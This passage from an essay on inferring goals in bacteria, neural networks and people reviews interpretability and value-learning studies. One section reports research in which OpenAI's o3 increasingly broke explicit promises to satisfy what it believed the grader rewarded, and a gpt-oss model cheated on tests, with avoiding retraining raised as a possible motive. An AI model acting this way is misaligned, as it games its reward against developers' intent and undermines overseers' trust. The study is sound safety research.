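The subtraction might have removed the network's desire for cheese, or only its ability to see it. Behaviour alone left the same question open for Adler's mutant bacteria and for the roundworms without AFD neurons. Here, further experiments on the activations help to answer it:

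- A cheese vector from one maze usually has no effect in another, unless the cheese is in nearly the same place in both. Removing a desire should work wherever the cheese is.
- Adding the vector does not make the network seek cheese more. This makes sense if the vector signals "there is cheese here", which the network could already see.
- In some mazes, the network behaves exactly as it does when there is no cheese.

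All three suggest that the vector mainly affects perception. The team's earlier post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, nevertheless describes subtracting the vector as a possible way to change an agent's goals. In the discussion, one reader asked why channel 55 should count as part of the network's motivation when it could be only the network's belief about where the cheese is. The reply was that "cheese-seeking motivation" is shorthand for whatever part of the computation draws the agent to a place that tracks the cheese, so changing the agent's belief about the cheese's location also changes the motivation.

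This choice of words matters little for a network that only ever walks towards things. The reader pointed out that it matters more for an agent that makes complicated plans, because nobody could reliably predict how such an agent would act on an altered belief. Editing its desires, if someone could find them, might have more predictable effects.

It is also unclear whether the channels represent cheese. Mini and colleagues identified them by moving a yellow picture of cheese around. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time. If the cheese network is similar, channel 55 might respond to anything yellow. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a similar case, a mouse that searches for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. An easy test would be to put a yellow gem in the maze and look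 at channel 55. But cheese was the only yellow object in the network's training, so even a clear response would not establish whether the channel represents cheese, yellow objects or the thing that ends the maze.

### Classifiers that look for goals

Mini and colleagues already suspected that their network sought cheese, so they knew what to look for. Xu and Rivera tried to detect goal-directedness in a language model without specifying a goal. They trained copies of Meta's open model Llama-2-7B further on maths problems. For some copies, the training signal came from one randomly chosen *token* (a word or part of a word) in each text, and for others it came from every token. They treated the one-token signal as the counterpart of a reward that an agent receives in only a few states. They expect such sparse rewards to favour policies that look further ahead.

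They trained a classifier to tell from a copy's activations which kind of training the copy had received, then tested the classifier on copies trained on a different set of maths problems. It correctly ranked one-token training as the sparsest, followed by ten-token training and then training on every token. Its accuracy was over 70% for copies trained on every token.

The classifier detects something that carries over from one set of problems to another. But its labels record how often each copy received a training signal, which is only analogous to goal-directedness. A copy that learns from one token per text also gets much less feedback, so the classifier might be measuring how far the extra training moved the model from its starting point. Ruling this out would require copies that had changed equally and a separate way of knowing which of them pursued goals.

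A classifier can also miss a goal that is present. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and classifiers given only the weights did no better than chance at identifying which task each network had learned. They conclude that networks can implement the same goal in too many ways for a probe to recognise it. However, running the networks on a few examples from each task would probably have distinguished them, so the weights may well contain the answer in a form those classifiers couldn't use.

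### A hundred people and Ms. Pacman

Explanations of a network's decisions are another way to give people access to its workings. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could identify an agent's goal from such explanations. They trained four agents to play *Ms. Pacman*, each with a different reward: for eating dots, for eating energy pills and ghosts, for surviving, or for losing a life quickly. They then showed 100 people explanations of an agent's decisions and asked which of the four goals it was pursuing, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Each person answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation.

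| Explanation | Correct | Correct when "very confident" |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 60.3% |
| Text and chart of the rewards it expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| Text describing its next action | 28.7% | 20.8% |
| Map of the parts of the screen that most affect its next action | 22.5% | 24.4% |

The video, which only shows more of the agent's behaviour, was the most helpful explanation. The chart of expected rewards worked well only for the agent that tried to lose a life, probably because only that goal had negative rewards. With the screen map, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. People seem to have assumed that the network used the same parts of the screen that a human player with the same goal would use.

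People who felt very confident did only somewhat better than chance with the reward chart, and little or no better than chance with anything else except the video. Towers and colleagues also found that people's ratings of how well they understood an explanation were unrelated to how often they were right. This suggests that whether a theory of a system's goals makes sense to someone is a poor test of whether it is correct.

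The test counts an answer as correct if it names the reward used in training, but CoinRun showed that an agent's goal can differ from that reward. An agent rewarded for eating dots might have learned to head for unexplored corridors, and a person who noticed this could not have said so in the survey. This probably affected the scores only slightly, because the agents played the same game in the survey as in training.

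### A language model's map of a grid

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The known goal here was an instruction to reach a certain square on a grid described in text. They compared the model's moves with the best possible ones. It made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

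When the key was useful, the model collected it and unlocked a door in every attempt. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. They suspect that the model had learned from its training texts that keys bring progress in games. The key would then be another proxy, like the attractants that *E. coli* follows even when they offer no food. The model still reached the square it had been told to reach in 98.9% of these attempts.

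A mistaken move could mean that the model was not trying to reach the square, or that it was wrong about the grid. To find out which, Arghal and colleagues trained *probes*, small classifiers that predict a fact from a network's activations. The best probe identified what was in each square with about 70% accuracy, using the activations just before the model began to reason. The resulting map was imprecise, but on average it placed the model and its destination within two squares of their true positions.

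Arghal and colleagues then checked the model's moves against this map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were optimal on the decoded one, which behaviour alone could not have shown. They take this as evidence that many failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

The evidence is weaker than the percentage suggests. On an open grid, two of the four moves are usually optimal, so many mistaken moves would count as optimal even on a map with the destination in a random place. The rate was 88% on fairly open grids but only 37% in mazes with a single route. Overall, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map, compared with about 87% on the real grid. If the map accurately recorded the model's beliefs, it should predict the moves better than the real grid does. Arghal and colleagues suggest that choosing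 a single most likely position for the destination discards the model's uncertainty.

It is also unclear whether the model uses the information that the probe finds. Arghal and colleagues copied in activations from a run in which the model or its destination was in a different place. Doing this in a single layer, at the points in the text where they had read the maps, did not change the model's moves. The moves changed only when they replaced the activations in every layer at once, either where the text describes the grid or just before the model answers. Replacing every layer where the text describes the grid is close to showing the model a different grid. In the cheese network, by contrast, changing one number could send the agent somewhere else, which is much better evidence that the network itself uses that number to represent a place.

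### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Language models can also learn about their *grader*, the automated process that scores their output, so earning its reward is another candidate goal. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) ask whether a model does what its developers intend or what it believes the grader will reward. The two goals lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, as the coin and the end of the level did.

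Here, changing what the model believes is the equivalent of moving the coin. Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. The first copy's documents implied that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the second copy's implied the reverse. Both copies then did a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. The first copy should break the promise more often than the second if the model follows the grader, and less often if it follows the leadership.

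They tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the later version was much more sensitive to what it believed about the grader. The same trend appeared, on average, in 14 coding tests where the conflict was over harmless style choices, such as which quotation marks to use. When the documents described a conflict between two parties other than the grader, the gap changed comparatively little. Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on models with known targets. In another test, a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests shifted by 86 points towards the grader's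 preference, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

They did not simply state the grader's preference in the prompt because the model might not have believed it, or might have recognised a test and done what it thought the testers wanted. Reading the model's written reasoning would not have been enough either. In one set of tests, two versions of o3 mentioned graders in 30–32% of their responses but took the action that suited the grader in 39–42%.

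In this design, the experimenters set the beliefs instead of inferring them, which deals directly with the problem McGregor and colleagues raised, that an observer cannot infer preferences without knowing beliefs. However, the documents may have changed more than beliefs. Both sets made the early version break its promise less often than before, and Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty made it more honest. Comparing two matched copies removes any such effect common to both.

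The experiment does not show why the model follows the grader. The model might want approval for its own sake, or it might want to avoid being retrained so that it can pursue some other goal later. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking, because in both cases the model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. A further experiment, based on Kenton and colleagues' test for whether an agent values something for its own sake, would be to train another pair of copies on documents implying that the grader's scores no longer have consequences. A model that wanted approval only to avoid retraining should then stop following the grader.

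## What the simple cases predict about inferring human values

John Wentworth's research plan is to sort out confusions about agency first and then attempt "ambitious value learning", which means building an AI that correctly learns human values and optimises for them. The *E. coli* challenge belongs to the first step. The argument for it is roughly that an AI that serves human values needs a way to work out what a physical system values. People have inconsistent values and limited computing power, so the method must cope with both. A bacterium has the same limitations and is much simpler, so a method that cannot identify what a bacterium values lacks some of the theory it will need for people.

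The last step is weak because a method could work on people by relying on something that cells lack. The system that learned route preferences from Google Maps trips improved its directions without anyone first explaining how a traveller made of atoms can want anything. In the comments on *The E-Coli Test for AI Alignment*, Alexei asked whether anything in the world does alignment for something else, and CronoDAS answered that humans usually try to make their pets happy. Owners often succeed at this without any theory of how animals can want things.

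Failing to infer a bacterium's goals therefore shows only that a method isn't general. Its designers should still be able to say which human feature it relies on and how far they can trust that feature. Most replies to Wentworth name such a feature.

### Wiser selves and honest answers

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, pointed to reflection as a difference between people and bacteria. A person offered a menu of slightly modified versions of themselves can try to pick the ones that best capture their real values, and those wiser versions can then choose among still wiser ones. Christiano conceded that this process might stall or end somewhere crazy. But it can't even start with *E. coli*, so the difficulty of inferring a bacterium's goals is little evidence about how the process would go for people.

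Wentworth agreed that a bacterium is useless for reasoning directly about iterated amplification, Christiano's proposal that people and AI assistants repeatedly work together to train more capable assistants. But he replied that if researchers lack the tools to think about the values of a single cell, they presumably also lack the tools to tell whether such a process converges on anything like human values. This is a fair point about checking the process, since detecting a failure requires some standard other than the process's own output. But that standard may not have to come from a theory that also covers cells. It might simply be whether many people, asked at each stage, still recognise what they care about.

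Gordon Seidoh Worley doubted that people have these easily extracted preferences. He thinks people apply the ideas of "decision" and "preference" afterwards to whatever process led from one state of the world to the next, and that humans don't differ from bacteria in any way that matters here. He may be right about the process, but Christiano only needs people to respond to the menu in an informative way, which a bacterium can't do, and this doesn't require a preference stored in the head. A more practical worry is that the response may depend on the time of day. In the morning a smoker might choose a version of herself who has quit, and after dinner one who hasn't.

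Rohin Shah listed three differences between an AI inferring human values and people inferring a bacterium's goals. The people who build an AI will know that they created it, they will have designed it, and they can answer its questions. Wentworth accepted the first two but not the third. He argued that both cases have a communication gap and that crossing it is the AI's job. A person might answer by typing yes or no at a prompt, and a bacterium by swimming up one of two liquid-filled channels on a small plate called a microfluidic chip. Shah replied that people can design a communication protocol into an AI, whereas with *E. coli* they would have to work out how the cells "communicate".

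Shah's argument is the stronger one. A cell offered two channels would swim towards whatever binds to its receptors, even an attractant it cannot digest, so its "answer" is only more of the same ambiguous behaviour. A person's answer can contradict their behaviour, so it adds a different kind of evidence.

What people say they want may be poor evidence of their values. A commenter called Shmi objected that people's answers are mostly rationalisations after the fact. Shah thought the answers still contain useful information, and Shmi agreed, as long as whoever asks can judge how reliable they are. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth said that when people name kale salad as their favourite food, he suspects they are thinking about how the answer sounds rather than what they enjoy eating. People also leave out requirements that don't occur to them. Someone who asks an AI how to make a strange new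 material won't think to add that it shouldn't cover the earth in solar panels to power the work.

An observer who listens to people needs to model how their values produce answers as well as choices. This adds a source of error, but the two kinds of error have different causes. For example, someone may praise kale because she wants to seem healthy, but that doesn't explain why she keeps eating it when she is alone.

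Charlie Steiner argued that people, unlike simpler systems, have internal parts that correspond to abstract ways of reasoning and planning. The situations people bring about in ordinary life are also physically more varied, which favours abstract descriptions of their behaviour over mechanical ones. For example, someone making tea in a strange kitchen moves quite differently from how she moves at home, though "making tea" describes both. If Steiner is right, a theory that researchers developed by studying cells might describe people at the wrong level of abstraction.

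### Returning no answer

The commenter mako yass argued that a correct function for finding a system's desires should be undefined for a bacterium, and that imagining a result might lead people further from understanding the function. Vakus Drake agreed that bacteria probably have no values, and compared the idea of a very intelligent bacterium to that of a superintelligent rock.

Wentworth did not answer mako yass in the thread. mako yass's reply changes what counts as passing the test but doesn't remove the test. A method that returns "undefined" for a cell and a definite answer for a person must contain a reason for treating them differently, and that reason is part of the missing theory. If the researcher decides beforehand to leave cells out, the method has learned nothing about them. Kosoy's score shows what a better attempt might look like, because it uses the same formula to find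 no significant goal in a push-button lamp and a strong one in a good go program.

mako yass also suggested starting with simple software agents that do have utility functions, in simple virtual worlds, and extrapolating from there. Researchers have since done a good deal of this in gridworlds. The extrapolation is the hard part, so it helps to look at each way that inference failed on the simple systems and ask whether it also fails on people.

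### One lunch, several goals

The most common failure was that several goals fitted the same behaviour. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) studied this in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, using invented characters who walk around a small grid looking for lunch. Alice sets off along the shortest path to a vegetarian café. At the last moment she turns off and eats at a donut shop along the way, although another branch of the same shop was closer to where she started. A rational, well-informed person would not take this route, whether they preferred donuts or vegetables.

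It does make sense if Alice discounts hyperbolically and doesn't foresee that she will. Evans and colleagues divide a future utility by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k sets how strongly the person discounts. In this example, which uses invented numbers, k is 1. The café gives a utility of 7 on arrival, and a donut gives 10 on arrival and −9 one step later. The nearer donut shop is two steps from the start, and the café is five.

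| Where Alice is | Donuts | Café |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10/3 − 9/4 = 1.1 | 7/6 = 1.2 |
| At the second donut shop, two steps from the café | 10/1 − 9/2 = 5.5 | 7/3 = 2.3 |
| Without discounting | 1 | 7 |

She slightly prefers the café at the start, so she sets off for it, but at the door of the donut shop she strongly prefers the donut. Another character, Beth, has similar preferences but foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer route to the café to avoid the shop.

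Evans and colleagues wrote a program that models agents with many combinations of preferences, beliefs, discounting and random error, and infers which combinations would explain a path. They then compared its inferences with people's. In the first experiment, 120 people learned that the character knew which places were open and had gone to the café twice before. For Alice's path, they gave the highest ratings to explanations that involved giving in to temptation, and for Beth's, to explanations that involved avoiding it.

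In the second experiment, people saw one path with no history and wrote their own explanations, 31 for Alice's path and 40 for Beth's. Now they often suggested that Alice didn't know the nearer shop was open, or that she liked the second branch better. Beth's route also led towards a closed noodle shop, and some suggested that she had wanted noodles and settled for the café. For each path, the three most likely kinds of explanation were the same for the program and the people.

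So the ambiguity does recur with people, in a form that no bacterium shows. *E. coli* cannot wrongly believe that a noodle shop is open or take a detour to avoid temptation. But learning about a couple of the character's earlier lunches and one fact about what the character knew was enough to change which explanation people favoured.

A third experiment tested this kind of reasoning against simply counting choices. The character ate donuts twice and went to the café once, by Beth's longer route. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the character preferred the café, and 27 of 50 people (54%) agreed. Evans and colleagues treat this as a majority that matches their model, but random guessing could also produce that split, so the result doesn't show that people can tell what the character wanted. It does count against the rule that a person prefers whatever they choose most often, since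 about half of the people rejected it.

The character was invented, so nobody could have checked the inferred preferences against real ones. Evans and colleagues used people's judgements as the standard, and they say that finding another standard is a priority. Their experiments are therefore weaker in one respect than a test with a known reward. They are still relevant to Armstrong and Mindermann's claim that people share assumptions about each other's preferences and mistakes, and the third experiment suggests that those assumptions can diverge after only three lunches.

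### Means and side effects

The attractants of *E. coli* and the temperature of a thermostat's sensor were proxies that an observer could mistake for the aim. People inherited similar proxies from evolution, as contraception and sweets show. They also acquire proxies by reasoning, and these are easier to study because an experimenter can change the beliefs behind them. For example, a woman who gets a flu vaccination probably does so because she expects it to keep her from getting flu, and she would presumably skip it if an experimenter told her that this year's vaccine doesn't work. There is no way to tell a bacterium that an attractant contains no food. We should therefore expect inherited proxies to be as easy to mistake for aims in people as in cells, and reasoned ones to be harder to mistake.

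Overflow products such as acetate looked like goals but were probably side effects. Beth's longer walk is a similar case in humans. In the first experiment, people rated "the character simply wanted a long walk" below avoiding temptation as an explanation. Evidently, people can recognize the walk as something the character put up with for another reason. An inference method that models only preferences and random mistakes would have more trouble, since it can explain the extra steps only as something the character wanted or as a mistake.

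Side effects of incompetence may be harder to recognise, because the person causing them may not know what went wrong.

### Ten people crash a lunar lander

Every method needs a behaviour model, and the roundworm example showed that an error in this model can make a missing sense look like a preference. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how accurate a model of a person has to be. If a small error in the model could ruin the inferred reward, learning values from behaviour would be hopeless, because nobody will ever have a perfect model of people.

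They first proved that a small error in the model of a person can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. For any task with continuous actions, any set of observed actions and any model of the person, there is a possible person who differs from the model as little as you like in every situation, but whose reward the observer will infer with a squared error more than half of the largest possible.

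In one example from Hong and colleagues, a person takes a single action, a number between 0 and 1, and the reward depends on an unknown θ. When θ is below 0.001, the person very strongly prefers a tiny range of actions, but the observer's model of the person omits this preference. The range is so small that the model differs little from the person overall. But the one action the observer saw lies inside it, so the action is overwhelming evidence that θ is near zero, and an observer relying on the model misses that evidence. Such a preference is unrealistic. The example resembles the imagined world in which any deviation brings doom, and Hong and colleagues call their construction adversarial.

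Their second theorem rules such people out. It requires the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downward as the reward parameters change, by at least some amount c. In plainer terms, if raising a reward has made an action less attractive, raising it further must not make that action attractive again. Then

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model,

where the error in the model is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real choices and the predicted ones, in the situations the person actually meets. A better model then guarantees a smaller limit on the error. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task in which the condition fails, so one cannot take it for granted.

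The guarantee can also be too loose to help, and the experiments are more informative. The paper gives a formula that limits the model's error when a person discounts the future more than the model assumes. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and a discount rate of 0.89 that the observer takes to be 0.9, the limit is about 9. An error that large would mean that the model typically gave the person's real choices probabilities thousands of times too low.

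Ten people played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires engines to land a spacecraft on a pad. The pad's horizontal position varied, and this was the "reward" the observer had to infer. Players generally failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, especially when the pad was away from the middle. An observer who assumed they were expert pilots could easily mistake the crash site for the pad's position.

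Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate the ten players' pooled flights and treated it as the true human. They then gave the observer a series of models that mixed expert play with this imitation in different proportions. The inferred position got closer to the real one as the share of imitation increased, and no small error in the model produced a terrible inference.

This is encouraging, but each model became more accurate by including more of the truth, which is unusually convenient. A psychologist who improves a theory of human error may fix one bias and leave another that used to cancel it. The imitation also merges ten people into one player. Hong and colleagues point out that reward learning doesn't specify whose reward to learn or how to combine different people's values, a problem that already arose with four or five bacteria on a slide and is bigger with eight billion people.

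Hong and colleagues' optimism seems to conflict with Skalse and Abate's proof that an arbitrarily small error in the discount rate can make the inferred reward useless, but the two results rest on different assumptions. Skalse and Abate allow every possible reward function. Hong and colleagues assume that the data would identify a single reward if the model were right, and in their experiments only one number is unknown. Their favorable results therefore depend largely on starting with a short list of candidates that includes the true one.

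### What the list leaves out

In the gridworld example with the circling triangle, adding one goal to the list of candidate goals reversed the conclusion. The lunar lander example has the same weakness, because the method would still infer that a player who found crashing more fun than landing was aiming for a landing pad.

Evans and colleagues' list did better, since few of the explanations that people wrote themselves fell outside its four categories. But the characters lived on a small grid with a handful of restaurants, and the program still lacked one natural explanation. In the first experiment, people could also choose the explanation that the character had gone to the café the last two times and wanted variety. The program gives each restaurant a fixed utility, so it cannot represent a wish to eat somewhere new. It would have to attribute such a person's choices to false beliefs,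 temptation or chance.

This failure should be worse for people than for anything else in the comparison. Biologists can list the chemicals that *E. coli* responds to, but nobody can list in advance everything a person might want for lunch.

### Do richer systems leave less doubt?

Dennett expected fewer interpretations to fit a thermostat as it gained senses and abilities. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about planners and rewards suggests that more interpretations fit a system when it is irrational, because an observer has to decide which of its choices were mistakes. People have many more senses and abilities than thermostats, and their mistakes are much more complicated, so the two predictions seem to conflict.

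The lunches give some support to both. If we allow that Alice may have false beliefs and temptations, her path has more possible explanations than under a strictly rational model. Her history then rules some of them out. Irrationality can also narrow the possibilities, as it did for the optimistic agent near a hole. If Alice had walked straight to the nearest donut shop, we would learn only that she preferred donuts at the time. Because she set out for the café and gave in on the way, we can infer that she values the café more, but not by enough to resist the donuts. If the café were worth 20 instead of 7, she would have walked past them, since 20/3 is more than 5.5.

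That inference depends on knowing what kind of mistake she makes. In simulations of random tasks and of driving, *Human irrationality* found that inference was much worse when the observer assumed the usual softmax rule but the agent had some other bias. In many cases, the observer did much better if it knew the type of bias, even if it got the strength wrong. Shah and his co-authors tried to learn biases from data and, as Hong and colleagues summarise it, concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge. Not knowing how a person errs increases the number of possible interpretations more than the amount of error does.

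Uncertainty in the situation can also help. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) analyses people who make yes-or-no decisions without knowing all the facts, and infers how they weigh one kind of mistake against the other. Suppose a doctor considers a missed disease four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. She should treat whenever the probability of disease is above 20%. If every patient has either a 1% or a 99% chance of being ill, her decisions would be the same with a threshold of 80%. But if she treats patients with a 25% chance and not those with a 15% chance, an observer can tell that her threshold is between the two. The paper proves that preferences are easier to identify when decisions are more uncertain, and that with uncertain enough decisions an observer can identify them exactly even if the person doesn't decide optimally.

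Neither prediction rules out the other, partly because they concern different things. Dennett's additions mostly settle what a system's states are about. Alice's life is rich enough to leave little doubt that her thoughts about donuts are about donuts, but there is more doubt about whether eating one was a mistake. A rich life also doesn't exclude the interpretation that a person is perfectly anti-rational. People would quickly reject that interpretation because of what they already assume about each other.

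### Values that explain other values

Even a perfect account of someone's choices covers only the situations they have faced. de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls this the value generalisation problem. For example, he would not like a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had the chance to show it by running away from one. The problem grows with an AI's abilities, because a more powerful AI can bring about more outcomes that nobody has reacted to.

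Many alignment researchers think that human values are too messy to predict in such cases. de Font-Reaulx disagrees. He argues that people value most things because of their expected effect on other things, so an observer who knows some of a person's values and beliefs can calculate others. His formula for the value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x).

Here r(o) is the value of outcome o for its own sake, and Impact(o, x) is how much o changes the expected value of some further outcome x, according to the person's beliefs.

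His example of Miriam and the flu vaccine can be worked through with invented numbers. Flu is worth −100 to her and a sore arm −1. She believes the vaccine cuts her risk of flu from 10% to 4%. The impact is −4 − (−10) = 6, and subtracting 1 for the sore arm makes being vaccinated worth 5. If she were already immune, the impact would be zero and being vaccinated would be worth −1. An observer who knew how she feels about flu could predict both results without having seen her at a clinic.

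He argues that IRL loses this structure. After observing Miriam get vaccinated, it may infer that being vaccinated is rewarding in itself. An AI that made this mistake might offer a vaccination to someone who is immune, and it would fail to infer that Miriam also cares about avoiding flu. The shaped reward in the three-state gridworld had the same fault, because it rewarded a stop on the way.

Many human values clearly have this structure, which helps an AI infer them in a way it can't with bacteria, but it is less clear how far the structure extends. De Font-Reaulx is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, wants no scorpion in his bedroom, but an AI could conclude this just from the statistic that hardly anyone does. Unprecedented catastrophes are a better example because no such statistics exist for them, and it is reassuring that an AI could infer our dislike of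 them from our attachment to staying alive. Inference is harder when a new technology is good for some things that a person values and bad for others. The formula then needs the weight the person gives to each, and small errors in these weights can change the sign of the answer.

Inferring a fear of flu from Miriam's vaccination also requires knowing what she believes. She would get the vaccine even if she thought it cut her risk by only two percentage points, and she would also get it if she needed a certificate to visit a hospital. And r(o) remains unexplained. A liking for sweet food doesn't derive from a desire for calories, because it persists after people have eaten enough. De Font-Reaulx cites neuroscience to support the view that the brain computes expected values, but that does not establish how many things people value for their own sake. If there are hundreds, his method still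 has to learn each one from behaviour or testimony.

Roundworms are a better candidate for testing the idea than *E. coli*, which is unsuitable because it stays attracted to a chemical even when the chemical leads to no food. Worms that value food should learn to seek the temperature at which they ate. Raising worms at 17 °C would check this prediction, but no one has yet tried it. Even a success would not show whether a worm works out the value of a temperature or has merely stored an association.

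A program would make a cleaner test. A designer could write an agent with a few built-in rewards and a model of its world, and keep some objects away from it. The inference method would have to predict, from the agent's other values, how it would treat those objects. The designer could then introduce them and check the prediction. Such a test could show that the calculation works when values have this structure, but not how much of a human mind has it. The language model that picked up keys with no door to open had apparently kept a habit that no longer served its purpose, and people have many such habits.

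De Font-Reaulx ends by asking what an AI should do for someone who values smoking only because they falsely believe that it hardly affects their health. Should it help them smoke, or serve the preference they would have if they knew better? No inference method resolves this. Evans and colleagues describe someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A third smoker might know the risks and accept them. It would be wrong for an AI to treat these three people alike, even though they all buy the same cigarettes.

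### What passing the test would show

Nobody has written down what a bacterium wants, so no method can pass Wentworth's test by matching known answers. The most a method could do for *E. coli* is predict the results of experiments its designers hadn't used, for example that the cells would follow an attractant they can't digest. It should also attribute no goal to a stone. No existing method does all this with one set of assumptions for cells, thermostats and programs. A method that did would show that its notion of a goal isn't just a human habit of speech.

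Success on an agent whose reward somebody wrote can be stronger evidence for a method than success on other agents, but it is often weaker evidence than it appears. The worm researchers, for example, recovered an invented value function from movements they had generated with their own behaviour model. In a harder test, one team would build an agent with a secret bias and another would infer its reward. Success would be good evidence that the method can still work when its assumptions about how an agent errs are somewhat wrong, as they certainly will be with people.

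Passing either kind of test would not show that a method can handle a smoker who wishes to quit. Serving people requires deciding which of their desires to count, and a system that cannot disown a desire doesn't test that ability. A bacterium, for example, is attracted to serine but has no opinion about that attraction.

Passing such a test could even mislead us about how an AI would treat humans. Vakus Drake suggested replacing the bacteria with mice, which more plausibly have preferences, but he thought the best way to satisfy a mouse would almost certainly be *wireheading*, which means stimulating its brain directly to produce the experiences it likes. If he is right, an AI that always recommended wireheading would do very well on the mouse test, and most people would be horrified if it did the same to humans.
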